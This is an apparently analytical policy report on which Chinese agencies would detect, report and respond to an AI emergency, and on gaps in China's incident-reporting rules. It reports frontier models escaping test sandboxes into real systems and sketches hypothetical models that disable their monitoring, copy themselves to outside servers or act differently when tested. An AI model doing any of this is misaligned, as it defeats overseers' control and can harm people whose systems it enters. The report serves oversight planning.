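Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk at a press conference for National Cybersecurity Week on 1 September 2026, according to 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Under the second, she described frontier models that had got around their sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments for testing) and gained unauthorised access to real systems outside, as Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reported. She attributed these incidents to "several tech giants", which fits the American cases of that summer.

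Her statement is more significant because of her position. Under the 2017 cybersecurity plan, her bureau of the CAC does the daily work of the national cyber emergency office, so it would probably handle the first hours of such an incident. She also described the danger as models that find weaknesses in software and use them to break into working systems, which fits the bureau's work.

The warning also had a political side. Wang's fifth risk was "technological hegemony", where she criticised export controls and accused some countries of using misleading test reports to discredit other countries' models. An official who wanted to make American companies look careless would have had good reason to mention their runaway models. But the problem is not confined to American models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, bypassed a test sandbox at the British government's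 AI Security Institute, although it did not go on to attack other companies' websites.

### Political content and untested dangers

The most common doubt about the CAC concerns its priorities. Sheehan traces its rules on algorithms and generative AI to a fear that these technologies would disrupt existing controls on online content. Its daily work has the same focus. Zhuang reports that between 2021 and 2025 the authorities ran more than 60 campaigns against online abuses, removed 828 million pieces of illegal or harmful information and took action against 170 million accounts. These campaigns are extensive practice in getting platforms to act quickly, which would help if a public chatbot had to go offline, but they are poor preparation for judging whether a model has copied itself to a server abroad.

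The CAC's known testing has the same tilt. In October 2025 Sheehan and Singer judged that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States. A month later the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology concluded that Chinese tests in general concentrate on models' compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests pay more attention to frontier risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The academy's own tests of coding models come closer to what the lead agency in an emergency would need. In one set, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. But the academy reports to the MIIT, so the CAC would have to ask for its help.

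More recent efforts have not clearly closed the gap. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported on a state-led safety benchmark for large models that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. National trials of AI for cyber defence drew 251 teams from 151 organisations, according to Zerkalo, so there is plenty of talent to call on for responding to cyberattacks. No comparable public programme is known for biology or loss of control. The CAC could have secret tests of its own, since Chinese agencies have obvious reasons not to publish which models have which capabilities.

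The CAC would have a narrower role in an emergency involving physical harm, because its powers apply to networks, data and online services. If a person used a chatbot to make a pathogen, the CAC could demand the company's records and order dangerous instructions removed from the Chinese internet. It could not quarantine a city, close a laboratory or distribute a vaccine.

Other agencies have also started to act on dangerous capabilities without the CAC leading. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have since released models with weaker offensive abilities, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship, according to Ding and Anderson. This is the best recent example of Chinese developers holding back a dangerous capability, though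 the companies may have had reasons other than the ministry's proposal.

### A wider remit since 2024

Much of this criticism describes the CAC of a few years ago. According to Sheehan, the agency and the bodies under it have since about 2024 also taken on psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical dangers of agents. The Cybersecurity Law, which makes the CAC the national coordinator of cybersecurity work, was also recently amended to address AI risk, though the new article names no department.

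The change has gone furthest with agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT issued joint guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers are to get better at noticing, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. Operational loss of control is a more modest concern than the framework's self-aware AI competing with humanity, and rules about it are far easier to enforce. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Unlike the framework, a mandatory standard would give regulators rules to enforce before an agent caused an emergency.

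The CAC's conferences provide weaker evidence. The agency organises the World Internet Conference, where an expert group in November 2025 proposed international emergency protocols for catastrophic AI risks, which could include suspending experiments and halting the deployment of models. But the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI, and AI Safety in China concluded that experts were driving the subject without much attention from the top leadership. In July 2026 the conference held a symposium on frontier AI risks, but much of the discussion reported in Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global* concerned disinformation, data leaks and ordinary software vulnerabilities.

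Zhuang's article best shows how far the change has gone at the top of the agency. He writes that it now governs data, algorithms, large models and agents as well as information, and he names "technology out of control" as a growing risk. His examples are deepfakes, poisoned training data, criminals exploiting agents, and algorithms that trap users in narrow streams of content. None involves a model that escapes its developer, as one would expect in an article about the online environment. He also writes that the most difficult problems often involve several departments, and calls for better ways to share information and to assess and handle cases jointly. If the CAC still needs these for online content, where nobody disputes its lead, it would need them much more in an AI emergency.

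## What the other ministries are responsible for

Whichever agency led the response to an AI emergency would have to rely on other ministries for most of its information and staff. The six most important are the MIIT for networks and data centres, the MPS for policing, the MSS for intelligence, MOST for science, the MEM for disasters and the NDRC for economic planning. Few of their mandates mention AI, and most cover older areas of work that an AI emergency would also affect.

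These ministries share a weakness that the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the "expertise-authority gap". The people who know most about frontier models tend to work in institutes that cannot give orders, and the agencies with that authority have few people able to test a model. The United States has the same problem. In China, the Asia Society found no body that both specialises in the risks of frontier models and has authority over all the fields those models affect.

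### The MIIT's networks and test institutes

The MIIT regulates telecoms operators and makes policy for the software and electronics industries. The published emergency plans give it only a supporting role. According to Sheehan, it does much of the technical work behind the CAC's AI regulations.

The MIIT's telecoms work could matter most if a model escaped. The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so a model that copied itself to an outside server would have to send a lot of data over a network. Telecoms operators' traffic records could show which addresses a data centre had contacted and how much data had left it, but not what an encrypted transfer contained. A laboratory that moves large files every day would also produce many similar transfers. The MIIT could probably narrow down where a copy had gone, but it would need the developer's help to be sure.

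The ministry also has some influence over the computers that models run on. Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and Politburo member, oversees industry. According to the Asia Society, he has influence over computing infrastructure, industrial automation and hardware standards through the MIIT and the agency that supervises state-owned firms. There is no public sign that the MIIT can see which models a given data centre is running. It would have to ask the operator, who might have to ask the customer renting the machines.

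The MIIT's best technical asset is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which tested coding models for their ability to produce attack code. CAICT was working on AI safety before ChatGPT appeared, and its January 2026 report on AI safety governance builds on a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI and a 2022 safety framework. The 2026 report describes defences against AI risks as still exploratory, and testing as harder than in ordinary network and data security. Companies already deal with the MIIT's institutes for testing and certification, which should make it easier for CAICT's engineers to gain access to a developer in a crisis. But CAICT is a research institute, so if the developer refused to hand over a model, someone with legal authority would have to step in.

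### The July 2026 benchmark and the ethics reviews

A second MIIT body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began building a safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026. Chen reported that the centre was recruiting companies and experts to help because it considered existing frameworks inadequate for safety governance. The benchmark will score generative AI on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Automated tools will stress-test models and feed them large numbers of unusual inputs, while people oversee the process. One aim is to make models more resistant to "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around their safeguards.

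The benchmark could help in an emergency because it measures resistance to jailbreaks, which a person seeking help with a pathogen might use. However, none of its six dimensions directly measures whether a model can run a cyberattack or copy itself. The benchmark is also meant to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's standard for registering AI services. The MIIT centre has probably reused the CAC's list, in which case the benchmark would mostly improve the measurement of risks that companies already test for.

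The ministry's role in ethics reviews has had less attention. MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), a draft issued jointly with ten other bodies, applies to AI research and development, which the CAC's register does not cover, as well as to finished products. Under the draft, a project's leader submits a file to an ethics committee, normally one inside the company or university. The file sets out the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and a plan for controlling risks, including misuse. The leader must report changes in the risk, and the committee can suspend or end the project.

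So a model that misbehaved before its release might have no CAC registration but still have an ethics file. In most cases, though, the file would be held by the developer's own committee, whose members the developer had chosen. Some projects need a second review by a panel that a ministry or local authority organises, with follow-up checks at least every six months. The MIIT and MOST were to write the list of these projects, so how much the government knows about unreleased frontier models depends partly on that list. The panel review can be waived where an existing registration scheme already checks for ethics.

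The draft also has an emergency procedure, under which committees must generally finish urgent reviews within 72 hours. It seems intended to speed up approval of research during a crisis, such as AI work on a new disease, and it does not give anyone a way to respond to an emergency caused by an AI model. These details may have changed in the final trial version of the measures, which the government issued in April 2026.

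### The MPS: cyber police and graded protection

The MPS has the strongest published mandate of the six for an event with a human culprit, because it leads on major social security emergencies and investigates computer crime. Its cyber police work under its 11th Bureau, the Cybersecurity Protection Bureau, which also runs China's graded protection scheme. The scheme goes back to State Council regulations of 1994, and the Cybersecurity Law later made it a general duty for network operators. In outline it works like this:

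1. The operator of a computer system places it on a scale from one to five, according to how much harm its failure would do to people, society or national security.
2. If the system is at level two or above, the operator registers it with the local police.
3. An approved testing firm checks the system against the requirements for its level, at least once a year from level three upward.
4. The police inspect, and tell the operator to fix what falls short.

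Hospitals, banks and power companies all have systems in this scheme, so in an AI-run attack the police would know which of the victims' systems were most important, who was responsible for them and what the last test had found. Investigators would want the police files, which cover many of the systems that might be harmed, as well as the CAC's register of AI services that might cause harm.

The scheme fits AI models themselves less well. It grades a system by the damage its failure would cause, so graders need to know what the system is for, but the same general-purpose model can support both a homework app and a hospital's booking system. Huanqiu reported that generative AI was a main topic at a conference on graded protection in Chengdu in January 2026. Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued there that generative AI has no certain safety boundary, partly because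 the computers and operating systems beneath it can never be free of design flaws. He said regulators needed to know how to measure AI's safety and deal with its failures before they could oversee it with confidence. On his account, the experts around the scheme did not yet have the measurements that a grading system needs.

The MPS has officers in every county, which no research institute can match, and they could reach a data centre or a suspect's flat within hours. They would be most useful if someone had used a model to attack a network or make a pathogen, because they could then look for that person. If a model had escaped during a safety test, there might be no suspect and perhaps no crime, and the officers would depend on engineers to tell them what to look for. The Asia Society doubts that the police and engineers have such a partnership yet. China's model testers do not appear to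 have built the links with the police that would let them test models under controlled or classified conditions.

### The MSS and Chen Yixin's call for a risk control system

The MSS gets its domestic authority mainly from the laws on espionage and state security. In the first hours of an AI-run cyberattack, it would probably be the agency best placed to say whether a foreign government was involved. It may also know more than other ministries about what foreign models can do. According to Sheehan, it takes part in testing and evaluation related to cyber vulnerabilities, but it publishes almost nothing about that work.

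The MSS may have technical staff who already work alongside the CAC's experts on AI. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center is listed as a contributor to a TC260 guide to the safe use of AI, released in draft in January 2026. Western cybersecurity researchers have long described the centre as part of the MSS, although the guide does not name its parent body.

The ministry's fullest public statement of its views is an article of 13 September 2026 in which its minister, Chen Yixin, called for China to move faster in building a system to prevent and control AI risks. He also called for cooperation between departments and a platform to supervise AI safety, which would monitor risks and give early warning, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His other proposals included stronger security reviews, more research on where AI is heading,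 specific laws on its development and use, and a regular series of guides to help companies and government departments avoid AI risks.

Chen's six risks are political security, cyberattacks, leaks and espionage, foreign technological monopoly, disruption of social governance, and military change. They do not include loss of control. He put political security first, saying hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply. On cyberattacks, he wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, as The Standard reported. He also worried that some Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.

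Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg story, called the article one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI and observed that Chen saw the dangers mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. That focus is natural for an intelligence minister, but it could skew the first assessment of an emergency. If a Chinese company's model broke out of a test and began attacking a bank, the attack might at first look like a foreign operation. An agency whose job is to find foreign operations would have good reasons to pursue that explanation, and hours could pass before anyone asked the company.

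*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the opening pages of Chen's article, where he sets out eight points from Xi's statements on AI. The first is that China must treat AI as a strategic industry, and the second makes innovation the main driving force and security the baseline. Even the minister responsible for state security put development ahead of his warnings, so his ministry might hesitate to recommend taking a leading Chinese model offline.

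Chen more likely wanted a place for his ministry in a system that others would mostly run than to lead it, though no public evidence settles this. The press accounts name no department that would run the platform, and the MSS could plausibly claim it. So could the CAC, which had already warned about AI risks that month and whose magazine published the article. It would have been odd for that magazine to print an open challenge to the CAC.

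### MOST after the 2023 reform

Ten years ago MOST would have been an obvious candidate to deal with a new kind of AI danger. It led the implementation of the 2017 national AI development plan and was probably the plan's main author. Its expert committees then wrote principles for AI ethics and governance, whose language still appears in Chinese policy documents. MOST also led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews in sensitive fields, including AI.

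In 2023 the Party revived the Central Science and Technology Commission and housed its office in the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), with the minister, Yin Hejun, as the office's director. Sheehan names Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Standing Committee, as the commission's chair. The ministry gave up some of its more marginal duties, such as agricultural science, and concentrated on strategy, planning, reform of the research system and "chokepoint" technologies, for which China depends on other countries. People in China told Sheehan that MOST was meant to become their version of the White House science office. He was unsure how far the parallel holds, because MOST is more directly involved in distributing research money.

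The reform gave MOST better access to the leadership but a smaller role in regulation. The change is clearest in ethics reviews. MOST started that work, but the MIIT took the lead when the government turned it into AI-specific rules. The 2025 draft left MOST with overall guidance of ethics supervision across all the sciences, and gave the governance of AI ethics to the MIIT together with other departments.

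If a model began to behave in a way that nobody had seen before, MOST could tell the leadership whether this was an ordinary fault or the first case of a problem that other laboratories would soon face. MOST funds much of the relevant research, so it should know which scientists to ask. The Asia Society says that the commission works through the ministry and through provincial Party committees for science and technology, which would give it contacts in the provinces where the laboratories are. But MOST has no known emergency team for AI, and Sheehan describes its part in domestic AI regulation as largely indirect. It would be an adviser and would probably join the response only if invited.

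### The MEM, which uses AI as a tool

The National Plan gives the Ministry of Emergency Management (MEM) the lead only on natural disasters and work safety accidents. It can send firefighters, rescue teams and people who know how to run a command centre. If an AI system caused an explosion at a chemical plant, the MEM would be the natural lead, whatever had gone wrong in the software.

The Ministry of Emergency Management's known work on AI consists almost entirely of using it. In March 2025 the ministry launched Jiu'an, an AI model for emergency staff across the country. Wei Pingyan, who is in charge of the ministry's science and information work, called it the "intelligent brain" of the national emergency command headquarters. The ministry trained it on technical documents, regulations and past cases in fields such as mining, hazardous chemicals and flood control, according to *China's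 emergency management authorities step up use of AI model* (Jiang, 2025). When an inspector photographs a workplace, the model can point out hazards, find the relevant law and suggest corrections. It also scans video for smoke, dust or dangerous crowds. During the flood season it turned weather alerts into task lists and issued warnings when it detected flooding.

Emergency officials who use a language model every day will have seen it make mistakes, and they may find it easier to picture one failing on a larger scale. The MEM's data centre also contributed to TC260's draft guide, so the ministry has at least one technical unit with an interest in making AI safe to use, though this falls far short of being able to examine a frontier model.

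The MEM also depends on DeepSeek because it built Jiu'an on the company's model. If an emergency began with a hidden flaw in that model, the officials managing the response might be using a closely related one. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the ministry can presumably keep running Jiu'an even if the company has to suspend its own service, but any flaw would remain. Before relying on Jiu'an's advice, the MEM would have to find out whether its version had the same problem, and it would probably have to ask DeepSeek or CAICT.

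### The NDRC's unpublished coordinating role

After the CAC, the NDRC has the strongest claim to coordinate the other agencies, but the least support for that claim in written documents. According to Sheehan, its apparent role in coordinating AI policy arose because ChatGPT's success persuaded China's leaders that the country was falling alarmingly far behind the United States and that they needed to rethink the balance between controlling technology companies and helping them grow.

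Sheehan is fairly confident that the role exists and much less sure how it works. He has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a working group drawn from across the government, and says he cannot confirm it. Nor does he know how effective the coordination is. His evidence falls into two groups:

- **What is public.** The NDRC's name has come second on important AI rules since mid-2023, and it has the lead in carrying out the State Council's plan to spread AI through the economy.
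- **What contacts have told him.** The working group belongs here, and so does the report that the China AI Safety and Development Association sits under the NDRC.

The public evidence shows that the NDRC has become important in AI, but not that it can convene other agencies in a crisis. For that, one has to rely on the second group.

The Asia Society offers some support. It describes the NDRC's AI work as appearing to rely on flexible task forces with staff from other ministries and local planning commissions. It also describes a reported leading group on semiconductors, with an office at the NDRC and an AI section under Huang Ru, a microelectronics specialist and NDRC vice-chair. That would fit what Sheehan heard about a vice-chair. But the Asia Society's wording is also cautious, and a group concerned with chip supplies isn't necessarily able to handle a runaway model.

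The NDRC would know a good deal about physical infrastructure. It ran the "Eastern Data, Western Compute" project, which moves data processing toward the western provinces, and now works on a national computing network. It also has emergency duties for electricity and supplies. If a large data centre went offline, it could help work out which hospitals or payment systems had no alternative, or where to find replacement computing power.

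The NDRC would know much less about the models. The Asia Society's analysts judge that it is not mainly a technical agency and that its AI work is about data centres and industrial policy. It could call on the safety association if it controls that body, but the association does not test models itself. Some of the association's members do, including CAICT, which answers to the MIIT.

The leadership seems to have given the NDRC its coordinating role because it wanted faster development and less heavy-handed control. In an emergency, the NDRC would be the agency most likely to point out the downsides of a shutdown. Somebody should make that case, since suddenly suspending widely used models could itself do harm, but it would be a problem if the same agency were chairing the emergency meeting. Still, the NDRC has said publicly that it will work on the AI emergency system, so its interest in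 safety goes beyond protecting growth.

### Where the mandates overlap

Several of these agencies could claim the same task in an AI emergency. The Asia Society describes the system as "fragmented by design", with agencies that pursue overlapping agendas and check one another's authority. It argues that this fragmentation has grown since the 2022 Party congress, as Xi has spread responsibility for AI among several senior leaders. If so, clearer drafting is unlikely to remove the overlaps.

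| Shared task | Agencies | What each would bring | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incidents | CAC and MPS | CAC: the national cyber plan and CNCERT. MPS: investigators and files on the victims' systems | Useful backup |
| Software flaws | CAC and MIIT | CAC: coordination and CNCERT's warnings. MIIT: manufacturers' reports and test institutes | Useful backup, except for flaws in the models themselves |
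| Computing infrastructure | MIIT and NDRC | MIIT: contact with network operators. NDRC: planning and electricity | Useful backup |
| Attacks that may be foreign | MPS and MSS | MPS: criminal investigation. MSS: foreign intelligence | Unclear until someone identifies the attacker |
| Unreleased models | MIIT and MOST | MIIT: rules on ethics reviews. MOST: research funding and scientific advice | Unclear ownership |
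| Monitoring AI risks | CAC, MSS and NDRC | CAC: the register of services. MSS: intelligence. NDRC: a promise to help build the system | Unclear ownership |
| Coordination across ministries | CAC and NDRC | CAC: the office of a Party commission. NDRC: an unpublished role in AI policy | Unclear ownership |

Overlap helps most where the agencies have different tools and a published rule already ranks them, as with cyber incidents. Under the 2017 plan, the CAC coordinates and the police keep their own role, so if CNCERT missed an intrusion, a police unit might still learn of it from a victim's report. The CAC and the police also have some practice working together. According to the Asia Society, the CAC's registration system for AI services draws on emergency teams with links to the MIIT and the MPS. The two could still clash, since the police will want to preserve evidence on a server that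 the CAC wants cleaned and back online.

Under China's 2021 rules on flaws in network products, the CAC coordinates, the MIIT receives manufacturers' reports and the MPS pursues people who exploit the flaws. This division would work well if an AI system discovered a weakness in a common router. It is less clear what happens when the weakness is in the AI model itself, for example if a certain prompt makes it give instructions for building a weapon. The developer might report that to the MIIT as a software flaw or to the CAC as a content problem, or might decide that neither set of rules applied.

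Neither the MIIT nor MOST is clearly in charge of unreleased models. The MIIT oversees the ethics rules and MOST knows the scientists, but the developer usually holds the records on a model. Each ministry could reasonably assume that the other was watching. Several agencies, however, want to monitor AI risks. If the CAC, the MSS and the NDRC each built a system, one might detect a danger that another missed. But the leadership could also receive three different accounts of the same event and, with no single agency responsible for comparing them, might take longer to believe any of them.

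The overlap between the CAC and the NDRC is the most serious, because it concerns which agency would convene the others. For a cyber incident, the lead agency is already published, and the NDRC would have little reason to contest it. For a model that had escaped but not yet caused damage, the CAC could cite its Party commission and its work on AI safety standards, and the NDRC could cite its three years of coordinating AI policy. Officials in the other ministries presumably know which agency's call they would have to answer. The two agencies might also split the work, with the CAC handling the incident and the NDRC its economic effects, which would be sensible if they had agreed on it beforehand.

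## How an AI danger would be detected and reported

China relies mainly on companies to notice an AI danger and tell the government. Since November 2025, companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and older rules require them to report software flaws and computer crime. Most of these duties apply only after a network has been harmed. A developer has no comparable deadline for reporting that its model deceives testers or could help someone grow a dangerous virus.

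### The four-hour clock

The CAC issued its measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents in September 2025, effective 1 November. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), the basic duty to report comes from the Cybersecurity Law and two later laws on data and personal information, and the measures create no new substantive obligations. They set out how companies should grade an incident's severity, whom to report it to and by when. They apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, which includes every AI company with a product online.

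Suppose an AI company in Hangzhou discovers one evening that its model has broken into a customer's servers and copied personal records. Under the measures, which China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* gives in English, the company would go through these steps:

1. It decides how serious the incident is. An annex uses the same four grades as the National Plan, and the duty to report starts at the second, relatively large. A leak of a million people's personal data reaches that level, and so does a direct loss of 5 million yuan, according to the law firm Han Kun's *数据安全事件频发，企业如何防御？* (2026).
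2. It reports to the cyberspace office of Zhejiang province within four hours. If the cause is still unclear, this first report need only identify the organisation and the affected systems and describe what happened, the damage so far and the steps taken. The rest can follow within 24 hours.
3. If the incident is major or worse, the provincial office tells the CAC in Beijing within an hour, and also informs the other departments at its own level.
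4. The company reports any important new findings immediately. Within 30 days of closing the incident, it sends a review of the causes, the harm, who was responsible and what it has changed.

The CAC should therefore hear of a major incident within five hours of the company noticing it. Because the five hours start only then, the measures don't help when a model's activity goes unnoticed for a week.

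Some organisations have shorter deadlines. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and payment networks, must tell the police and the authority that protects their sector's systems within one hour. If the incident is major, those bodies have another half hour to tell the CAC and the MPS, as Huanqiu reported. Central Party and government bodies have two hours to tell their own cyberspace offices. Han Kun notes that the central bank's rules can shorten a financial firm's deadline to an hour.

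If a model broke into a power company's network, the company would have one hour to report the intrusion and the developer would have four. Beijing could learn of the intrusion well before anyone there knew that an AI system was behind it. The company's report would go through the energy authorities and the police, and the developer's through a provincial cyberspace office, so somebody at the CAC would have to realise that both described the same event. Companies must pass on leads about likely attackers, methods and exploited weaknesses, which would help. But it is unclear whether the developer would have to report damage to someone else's network.

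The penalties give companies some reason to report promptly. A company faces heavier punishment if its late, missing or false report leads to serious harm, but may get a lighter penalty or none if it took reasonable precautions and reported on time. The law firm Han Kun advises clients to work out in advance which data and losses would cross the reporting threshold, to avoid both missed and excessive reports. A company following that advice would have little reason to report a strange event that fell below the threshold.

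China's criteria for the gravest cyber incidents fit AI poorly. Mondaq's *China's new cyber incident reporting rules* lists some of the criteria, including disruption to more than half of a province's population, transport or utility failures affecting over 10 million people, and leaks of 100 million people's data. Another covers illegal content that stays on the homepage of an important government or news site for six hours or draws a million views. A model that had copied itself to a rented server and done nothing else would meet none of these criteria, although many experts would consider that more alarming than the incidents listed.

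### Flaws, break-ins and the police

A slower channel covers software flaws. The MIIT, the CAC and the MPS jointly issued a rule on vulnerabilities in network products in July 2021, and it took effect that September. According to Han Kun's *《网络产品安全漏洞管理规定》简评* (2021), the rule covers hardware and software, and binds product makers, network operators and people who look for or publish flaws. A company that learns of a flaw in its product has two days to report it to the MIIT's platform for sharing information on threats and vulnerabilities.

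Vulnerability reporting is the one channel that clearly works before any harm occurs, because a flaw is reportable even if nobody has exploited it. It fits AI best when the flaw is in the software around a model. If a bug let an AI agent out of its sandbox, the maker of the sandbox would have to report the bug. A model's skill at writing attack code is much harder to describe as a product flaw, since customers pay for models that write code well.

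The rule also bars researchers from disclosing the details of a flaw before the manufacturer has had a reasonable chance to fix it, a provision that The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* describes as controversial. For an ordinary program, the delay protects users until a patch is ready. If the rule applied to a weakness in an AI model, the delay could be long because the developer might have to retrain the model, and meanwhile the hospitals and banks using it would not know to take precautions.

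Several rules require reports to the police. Han Kun cites an article in the regulations on protecting computer systems that gives the victim of an illegal intrusion 24 hours to report it to the local police. Under the 2025 measures, any operator that suspects a crime must also report it promptly, though the measures set no number of hours. After an AI incident, a company might not know whether a crime had occurred. If a model broke into an outside server during a safety test, for example, the server's owner would have suffered an intrusion that no person intended. The owner would probably call the police anyway, but the developer might spend the first day consulting its lawyers.

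The theft of a model's weights could also fall under the MIIT's emergency plan for data security incidents in industry and telecoms. The plan covers data that has been tampered with, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used. Weights are files, so stealing them is at least arguably a data incident. The plan has its own four severity levels and puts the MIIT's internal cybersecurity group in charge, under a national mechanism for coordinating data security. The same theft might also be a cybersecurity incident for the CAC and a crime for the police.

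| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 incident measures, critical infrastructure | An incident that is relatively large or worse | The sector's protection authority and the police | 1 hour; another half hour to the CAC and the MPS if major |
| 2025 incident measures, central Party and government bodies | Same | The body's own cyberspace office | 2 hours; another hour to the CAC if major |
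| 2025 incident measures, everyone else, including most AI companies | Same | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours; another hour to the CAC if major |
| 2021 vulnerability rule | A security flaw in a network product | The MIIT's platform | 2 days |
| Regulations on protecting computer systems | Illegal intrusion or a similar crime | The local police | 24 hours |

These deadlines are short by international standards. Zhang and colleagues report that the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. California's law on large AI developers allows 24 hours for the most urgent cases, and from January 2027 New York's allows 72 hours. The foreign rules, however, are about AI. A Californian developer must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death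 or serious injury, even if no one has been hurt and no network has been damaged. By contrast, a biological danger might never trigger the Chinese measures.

### TC260's emergency guide

TC260 tried to fill part of this gap with its emergency response guide for generative AI services. Zhang and colleagues call the guide China's first attempt at a structured playbook for such emergencies. TC260 circulated a draft in December 2024, adopted the final text on 15 September 2025 and published it a week later.

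Among the guide's ten categories of incident are harmful content and data leaks. As MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports, a provider places an incident at one of four levels by considering how important the affected services and data are, how much the business has lost and how much harm society has suffered. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* summarises what happens in each phase:

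1. In the preparedness phase, the provider writes a plan for each category and level of incident, sets up a response team, trains its staff and holds drills. It also builds a library of known risks, maintains lists of keywords, strengthens its systems against attack and arranges outside help.
2. In the monitoring phase, it decides what to watch, analyses the data and sets up automatic alerts.
3. In the response phase, the team judges what has happened, activates the plan, investigates, deals with the problem, and then restores and tests the service. It reports incidents at "Level 3 and above" at once and lesser ones routinely.
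4. In the review phase, it evaluates its performance, runs simulations and records what it has learned.

Chinese emergency scales usually make level one the most severe. If the guide does too, only the mildest of its four levels can wait, which matches the threshold in the CAC's measures. A company would then use the guide to recognise an incident and the measures to find out where to report it. The guide also applies to government departments that respond to incidents, but nearly all the tasks in the four phases are ones that only the provider's staff could do.

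Much of the guide is adapted from older cybersecurity documents. Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) reports that the guide takes its incident categories from one existing standard and draws on another, from 2017, for the management measures in the preparation stage. This makes the guide easy for an ordinary security team to use, but less helpful to a team facing a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The consultancy Trivium China emphasized content control, titling its analysis *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), but acknowledged that the guide also covers cyberattacks.

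Following the guide is voluntary, but provincial cyberspace offices may give it some force when companies register their AI services. The national standard behind the registration tests expects providers to be able to respond quickly to emergencies, and a company that needs a plan for this would naturally copy the guide. A company whose plan exists only on paper could probably still register. Han Kun complains that many companies adopt template plans for data incidents that have no real substance. It urges them to practise responding to the most frequent, high-risk events, such as ransomware and leaks of user data. This advice makes commercial sense, but a company that followed it would never rehearse a loss of control.

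### Models still inside the company

The first gap concerns unreleased models, which the 2023 measures on generative AI exempt. TC260 wrote its emergency guide to help carry out those measures, so the guide is also aimed at companies that provide services. The CAC's incident measures apply to a developer's internal network, but only when something has damaged that network or another one.

Suppose a developer's safety team finds during testing that a new model tried to switch off its monitoring software. The attempt failed and did no damage. The team leader would probably tell the company's ethics committee. Whether the company then told the government would depend mostly on its managers' judgement. They might well call an official they know at the CAC or the MIIT, since Chinese AI companies deal often with both. But a phone call would give the official less information than a standard report,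 and other agencies might never hear of the incident.

Failed attempts of this kind are among the best early warnings, but companies have reasons to keep quiet about them. Publicity could delay a release or help a competitor, and a false alarm caused by a faulty test would be embarrassing. Zhang and colleagues recommend setting up dedicated channels between frontier developers and the authorities before an emergency. They also want companies to share information about threats and weaknesses with one another, as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to do.

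### Dangerous abilities before any harm

A model can also be dangerous while behaving as its developer intended. If tests showed that it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, there would be no incident to classify and probably no software flaw to report.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). They pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. An updated version in July 2025 added the risk of misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

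Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. They read this as a persistent gap between voluntary commitments and practice. The survey is weaker evidence of how much testing takes place, because a company can test without publishing, as DeepSeek reportedly has. It does show that officials cannot look up results for most leading Chinese models, so they would have to ask developers and know which questions to ask.

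At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Zhang and colleagues report that eight had not done so, including five from outside China and all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. Some American companies have gone further by promising to tell their government about dangerous models. Anthropic promised to notify a US agency when a model needed stronger security than the company's ordinary level, and Google DeepMind said it would share information when a model reached a critical capability level. These promises are also voluntary, and companies can revise them.

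The Chinese government can also detect dangers by testing models itself, as CAICT did with coding models. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so a state laboratory can often download and examine a model without the developer's cooperation, but by then anyone else can download it too.

### Copies that no company can see

Most of the reporting system cannot track a model once its developer publishes the weights. The developer can monitor conversations on its own service, as the TC260 guide recommends, but it receives no data from copies running on private machines, and someone using a copy to attack a network will not report themselves.

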